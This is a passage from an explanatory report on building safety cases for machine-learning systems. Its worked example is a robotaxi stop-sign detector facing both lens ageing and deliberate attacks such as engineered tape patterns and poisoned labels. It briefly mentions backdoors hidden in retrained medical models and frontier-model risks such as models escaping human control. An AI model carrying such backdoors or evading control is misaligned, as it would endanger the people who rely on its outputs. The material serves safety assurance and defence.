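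| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems | A threat analysis and a cybersecurity case |

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended function. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption fails when a car must interpret surroundings its makers only partly understand. The Tesla crashes in glare and dust are the kind of problem the standard addresses, because a camera can work without a fault and still not detect the vehicle ahead.

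ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in vehicle electronics. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its ratings for physical injury from ISO 26262, so safety and security teams at least rate injuries on the same scale.

They measure likelihood differently. ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by how feasible they are, not by how often they will happen. One of its methods considers the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. This is close to the claim about effort that the taxi company could defend, for example that finding a pattern that fools the detector takes six weeks' work.

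ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and keep up communication with them, so that the teams can exchange relevant information. The requirement doesn't specify when they should do so or who decides when they disagree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance gives more help with structuring the exchange, but it is voluntary.

Tape on a stop sign doesn't fall clearly under any one of these documents. A security team may leave it out because nobody has touched the car's electronics, and a safety team may leave it out because somebody did it on purpose. A sensible safety team would include damaged and defaced signs among its road conditions, which would cover the football stickers but probably not a pattern that an engineer chose from 500 candidates because it fooled this particular detector. The company should therefore name one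 team to handle such engineered patterns.

### Planned changes and cybersecurity in US medical devices

A medical device company that retrains its model must normally ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review each significant change. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve plans for some changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company that follows its approved plan can release the updated model without a new application.

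Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a model that finds tumours in scans, provided that the model still detects at least 95% (an invented figure) of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If somebody has planted a backdoor in the new training data, the model could score 96% and the company could put it into use without breaking the plan. To catch the backdoor, the plan would also need checks on where the new scans came from and who labelled them.

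Rules on attack come partly from statute. The 2022 law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, to provide security updates, and to list the device's software components. Monitoring a model for drift has a weaker legal basis. The FDA recommended it in draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, and general rules on reporting injuries and keeping devices safe also apply. The US rules are thus more specific about attack, while Article 15 is worded more strictly on errors.

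The same draft guidance lists performance drift as a cybersecurity concern, because an attacker might shift the data a model receives. A manufacturer could therefore have to discuss drift once as a change in patients and again as a possible attack. This repetition seems useful, since the two discussions would lead to different checks.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance comes closest to the linked arguments that Johnson and Kelly proposed. It treats security and safety risk management as distinct processes, and advises manufacturers to ensure that controls for one kind of risk do not create risks of the other. It also recommends judging attacks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data cannot supply a reliable probability. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have reason to ask whether an attacker could use a safety shutdown to stop treatment. But the guidance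 is not binding, and it does not specify how often safety and security teams must compare their work.

### What frontier AI developers promise

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, usually start from what a model can do. After summits in the UK and South Korea, 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. McDermid and colleagues describe early versions from two companies.

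| | Early dangers considered |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Models that acquire resources for themselves, biological threats, cyberattacks, and faster AI development |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and models that escape human control |

Most of these dangers involve somebody misusing the model, and Google DeepMind planned its protections accordingly, with security measures to stop anyone stealing the model and deployment measures such as filters and expert testing. Other dangers come from the model's own behaviour. A safety case that divided all causes into ordinary changes in the model's surroundings and attacks by people would leave these out.

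McDermid and colleagues contrast this approach with traditional safety engineering, which judges a system in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to limit its grip around frail residents. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. If a company moved its robots from factories to care homes, the danger would change, but a framework based on capabilities would still give the robots' model the same rating.

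Published safety cases for frontier models have a related weakness. Feakins and colleagues find that these cases focus on the decision to release a model and include much less about evidence from the rest of its life. Some do include monitoring after release. For example, the misuse safety case described earlier allows time to respond when attackers find new ways past the safeguards. But it does not cover the ordinary change that occurs when well-meaning people start using a model for something its developers did not test.

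OpenAI's early framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, had the company evaluate its models before release. But the public can change how it uses a model long after that without OpenAI having to approve anything, as happened when people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. To catch such changes, the company would need a trigger for a new review after release, such as a rise in the share of conversations about health or relationships.

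Incident counts could serve as such a trigger. An early Google DeepMind framework called for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the most serious harms, any number above zero is too high. They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to intervene. If a filter that normally blocks 200 requests a day starts blocking 2,000, the developer should investigate, whether the cause is a new attack or a class of students with an unusual assignment.

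The developer may also change a model without the knowledge of the companies that build products on it. The amended AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The rule doesn't mention updates, so the maker would be wise to ask for notice of them in the agreement. It should also ask for notice of security incidents, since the supplier may otherwise tell the engineers about updates but only the lawyers about break-ins.

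## One safety case built in three ways

None of these rules prescribes a layout for the argument, so the taxi company could build its safety case in any of three ways. The figures in the example below are invented.

The top claim is always that the taxi does not enter a junction against a stop sign. The taxi stops if either its camera or its map reports one. As before, the company accepts one missed stop in 100 million approaches, so the detector may miss one sign in 500,000 if it and the map fail independently. The company has five kinds of evidence:

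- Field tests: the taxis made three million approaches without missing a sign, all with lenses less than six months old.
- Sensor-fault tests: the detector stayed within its limit until haze on the lens scattered 20% of the light.
- Red-team results: testers with tape, four hours and no copy of the detector failed in all 300 attempts to hide a sign from a clean camera.
- Supplier controls: the camera maker signs its firmware and announces changes to its parts, and a second person checks a sample of the picture labels.
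- Live monitoring: each taxi compares its camera with its map at every junction and reports any disagreement.

### Two separate arguments

- The taxi does not enter a junction against a stop sign.
  - Safety argument: ordinary change causes at most one missed stop in 100 million approaches.
    - The detector misses at most one sign in 500,000 in the approved city (field tests).
    - It stays within that limit while lens haze is below 20% (sensor-fault tests).
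    - The company finds out if the detector gets worse (live monitoring).
    - Assumption: the software is approved and the labels are honest.
  - Security argument: the attackers in the threat model have little chance of making the taxi miss a sign.
    - Someone with tape, four hours and no copy of the detector succeeds in at most 1% of attempts (red-team results).
    - Nobody can install software that the company has not approved (supplier controls).
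    - A labeller who plants a backdoor will probably be caught (supplier controls).

The safety argument could follow AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with its own example of a stop-sign detector. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

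AMLAS has many provisions for ordinary change. In the example, the detector must perform well across different levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage. Those levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can really occur. The developers also log their assumptions about the sensors, the software and the inputs, and argue that they can manage any assumption that fails in service. Monitoring covers both the component's performance and wider changes that could make its requirements wrong. For instance, when doctors began using a prostate-cancer tool assured with AMLAS, they met a hazard that the designers had not listed, in which the diagnosis was right but the map of the tissue was incompletely marked.

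Attack gets much less attention, and none of the six stages is a threat analysis. A defaced sign could enter the example as "damage", which is graded none, minor or severe. Those grades suit rust and dents, but a narrow strip of tape might count as minor damage and still hide the sign. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset", but their examples are difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

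Averages can also hide an attack. One requirement in the example is that the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. If the misses are scattered, the taxi has many more frames in which to detect the sign. But if the company averaged over all signs, it could meet the requirement even if the detector missed one sign in 20 in every frame, as it would after a successful attack with tape.

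Two kinds of evidence fit this structure badly. It lists live monitoring under safety, although a disagreement between camera and map may be the first trace of an attack. The security team handles the camera maker's notices as supplier controls, but a notice about a new lens coating matters most to the safety team. The structure also has no place for a mixed cause, such as an attacker deleting a sign from the map and waiting for a taxi with a dirty lens.

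### A single argument organised by loss

- The taxi does not enter a junction against a stop sign.
  - The computer knows about the sign in time, whatever has gone wrong.
    - Sign hidden or altered, by a branch or by tape: the camera or the map still reports it (field tests, red-team results).
    - Poor image, from an ageing lens or sprayed paint: the detector copes, or the company finds out (sensor-fault tests, live monitoring).
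    - Detector badly trained, through too few night pictures or poisoned labels: checks find the fault before launch (field tests, supplier controls).
    - Sign missing from the map, through a late report or a forged notice: the camera still sees it (field tests, live monitoring).
  - The taxi brakes when the computer tells it to (no evidence yet).
  - These protections do not cause another kind of crash (no evidence yet).

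Starting from the loss shows that none of the five kinds of evidence covers the brakes or a taxi that stops suddenly in front of a lorry. Strictly, the last line doesn't support the top claim, since a taxi that never left the depot would also satisfy that claim. The line still belongs in the argument because the company wants to prevent injuries, and missed signs are only one cause of them.

The four categories in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) can be used to sort the evidence without first dividing it by cause. They are the measured failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses in the model, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken during design. The field tests belong to the first category and live monitoring to the third. Sensor-fault tests and red-team results belong to the second, where "robustness" covers both natural disturbances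 and deliberate manipulation. Checks on the labels fit among the design measures, but the signature on the camera's firmware has no obvious place, because Burton deals with weaknesses in the trained model.

Burton's scheme still requires separate figures for different kinds of error. A protective measure gets credit for the share of dangerous errors it catches, which engineers call its diagnostic coverage. Suppose an image-quality check catches 95% of the misses caused by haze but only 5% of those caused by tape, because a taped sign still gives a sharp picture. If nearly all the misses in the company's records came from haze, a single figure of 95% would look well supported but be far too high for tape.

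The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, also from York, makes the argument about the model part of a larger case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with ethics, including whether the people who bear the risk also share the benefit. For the taxi, those people would include pedestrians who aren't using it. Below the ethics argument is one about the whole system, and below that is one about the model.

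For ordinary change, the system argument has two claims: that the system is safe within its defined operating context, and that it remains safe outside it. Under the second claim, the company can argue that a taxi with a very hazy lens slows down or stops. A taped sign is harder to fit into this argument, because it can appear well within the defined context.

In the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues deal with attacks partly through red-teaming, which they put mainly under general-purpose models, such as the language model that updates the taxi's map. They base the argument for single-purpose models, such as the sign detector, on AMLAS. There they mention adversarial examples as one way to improve the data, but they include no separate claim that would cover the 300 attempts with tape. They recognise the wider problem and call for closer integration of safety and security assurance.

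### Two linked arguments

- The taxi does not enter a junction against a stop sign.
  - Safety argument: ordinary change causes at most one missed stop in 100 million approaches (field tests, sensor-fault tests).
  - Security argument: the attackers in the threat model have little chance of making the taxi miss a sign (red-team results, supplier controls).
  - Links: each argument still holds when the other team's findings change.
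    - The security team shows that the software is approved and the labels are honest (supplier controls).
    - The safety team confirms that lenses in service are as clear as those in the tape trials (sensor-fault tests).
    - Both teams receive every report of a disagreement between camera and map (live monitoring).
    - The camera and the map do not fail together, by accident or on purpose (no evidence yet).

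All five kinds of evidence fit here, and the last line shows the mixed cause. But there is no natural place for decisions that affect both teams, such as whether to keep the taxis running while the security team checks a suspicious label, so the company has to name someone to make them.

Templates from Adelard, the British consultancy behind security-informed safety, can help with the links. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Users record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, then answer them by adding evidence or changing the argument. The taxi company could write each link as a defeater, such as "The labels may be dishonest", a doubt about the safety argument that the security team has to answer.

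To handle change, the templates split the top claim into one claim that the system is safe at deployment and another that it stays safe afterwards. They also place three kinds of guard around the model. An environment guard checks for unfamiliar conditions, a health guard for signs that the model is unstable, and a behaviour guard for implausible outputs. A separate template covers updates.

Bloomfield and colleagues' guidance on attack consists mostly of warnings. Its listed defeaters include poisoned data and a failure to consider how safety and security interact. They also note that an attacker could trigger a guard to put the system out of service. But they leave the threat model out of scope, and observe that showing security would need a different set of lower-level claims.

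The templates also show how much depends on the missing evidence about joint failures. If five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that rain or a gap in the training data can make sensors fail together. An attacker could deliberately make the camera and the map fail together.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes building a safety case from several chains of claim, argument and evidence "stitched together". One chain might cover robustness and another might cover safeguards against misuse.

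Their pattern for change supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The company shows that it controlled the update, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that its safety indicators are within set limits. But the comparison needs enough data. In their own case study of scoring government tenders, an AI system and a person disagreed 2.8% of the time, while two people disagreed 3.0% of the time. With 200 test cases, that difference is less than half a case, so it is weak evidence that the AI made the process slightly better.

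The most useful pattern for attack covers risks that appear only during testing. The developer finds a failure, explains it, fixes it, and tests again to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold. This suits red-team findings, as long as the new testers know about the fix and try to get round it.

### When the lens coating ages

Suppose the coating on the taxis' lenses slowly turns cloudy in the sun. Haze rises by 1.5 percentage points a month and passes 20% in the fourteenth month. By the twentieth it is 30%, and the detector misses one sign in 2,000. Since the map omits one sign in 200, the taxis miss one stop in 400,000. At 6,000 approaches a day, they miss a stop about every 67 days, whereas the company's limit is one every 46 years.

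The field tests no longer support the claim about the detector, because those tests used newer lenses. The claim based on the sensor-fault tests is still true, but it no longer applies to these taxis. The monitoring claim should still hold, because the camera would now miss about three signs a day, compared with at most four or five a year when the detector was within its limit. The safety team has to replace the lenses and, until then, keep the affected taxis off the road or limit where they drive.

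With separate arguments, the haze would not appear to affect the security case, and the security team would have no reason to repeat the tape trials unless the safety team happened to mention it. Those trials used a clean camera, and a smaller piece of tape might be enough to fool a cloudy one. Image models trained on attacks have also resisted them less well in fog and low contrast.

In the single argument, the part about poor images fails, and the same group can check whether the part about altered signs still holds. The linked arguments require that check. The safety team must tell the security team that the lenses have changed, and the security team must then repeat the tape trials or withdraw the 1% figure.

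The published methods would help only if the company had planned for ageing. In AMLAS, the coating's expected life belongs in the assumptions log. Lee and colleagues' update pattern needs an extra trigger, because the coating ages without anyone updating the system. The company could require a new haze test when a lens is 12 months old.

### When someone defaces a sign

Now suppose strips of tape appear on one stop sign and the detector no longer recognises it. If the sign is on the map, the taxi stops anyway and reports the disagreement. If it is one of the few that the map omits, taxis drive through the junction without stopping about 20 times a day. The monitor reports nothing, because the detector finds no stop sign there and the map shows none.

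The top claim is then false, but the claims below it may all still be true. The safety argument covers only ordinary change. The red-team claim allows up to 1% of attempts to succeed, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who has a copy of the detector. The mistake is in the step from the lower claims to the top one, which assumed that the lower claims together covered everyone who might alter a sign.

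Burton's formal condition allows a similar mistake. It requires the model's output to be acceptable for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions. If the company lists "nobody has altered the sign" as an assumption, the taped sign cannot violate the condition, even if many taxis encounter it. Burton says a safety case needs further arguments to show that the assumptions hold in operation. The company could regularly inspect signs on public streets, but it could not guarantee that they stay unaltered between inspections.

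The first steps are the same in all three structures. The company keeps its taxis away from the junction, photographs the sign and asks the road authority to replace it. After that, the structures lead to different work:

- Separate arguments: the safety team might treat the tape as vandalism and count similar signs, while the security team tests whether the pattern works elsewhere. Unless a rule names who starts, each may leave the case to the other.
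- Single argument: one group does both jobs. It also has to stop relying on the 1% figure for anyone who has seen the pattern.
- Linked arguments: the report goes to both teams. The security team also checks whether someone removed the sign from the map, and the safety team looks for other signs that the map omits.

Replacing the sign fixes the problem at only one junction. If the tape was a prank by someone who knew nothing about the detector, replacing the sign may be nearly enough. If someone chose the pattern because it worked, the company also needs to change the detector or strengthen the map before the pattern appears elsewhere.

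### Change and attack side by side

The company can use the entries below in any of the three structures.

| | Ordinary change | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Method of analysis | Hazard analysis of faults, wear and operating conditions | Threat model and attack trees |
| Form of claim | The detector misses at most one sign in 500,000 under stated conditions | Someone with stated access and effort succeeds in at most 1% of attempts |
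| Evidence | Field tests and sensor-fault tests | Red-team results and proof that supplier controls work |
| Monitor | Lens haze, and missed signs for each taxi and the fleet | Access logs, label records and repeated misses at one junction |
| Response | Slow down or stop, then replace the part or retrain | Slow down or stop, then save the logs, shut out the attacker and check the data before retraining |
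| Event that ends the claim's validity | Haze above 20%, a new sign design or a new city | A published pattern that works, a stolen copy of the detector or a leaked key |

Companies may neglect the last row most easily, because it matters only after launch. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring during operation and to decisions about what to do next. The taxi company could name, beside each claim, the person who must withdraw it when its ending event occurs.
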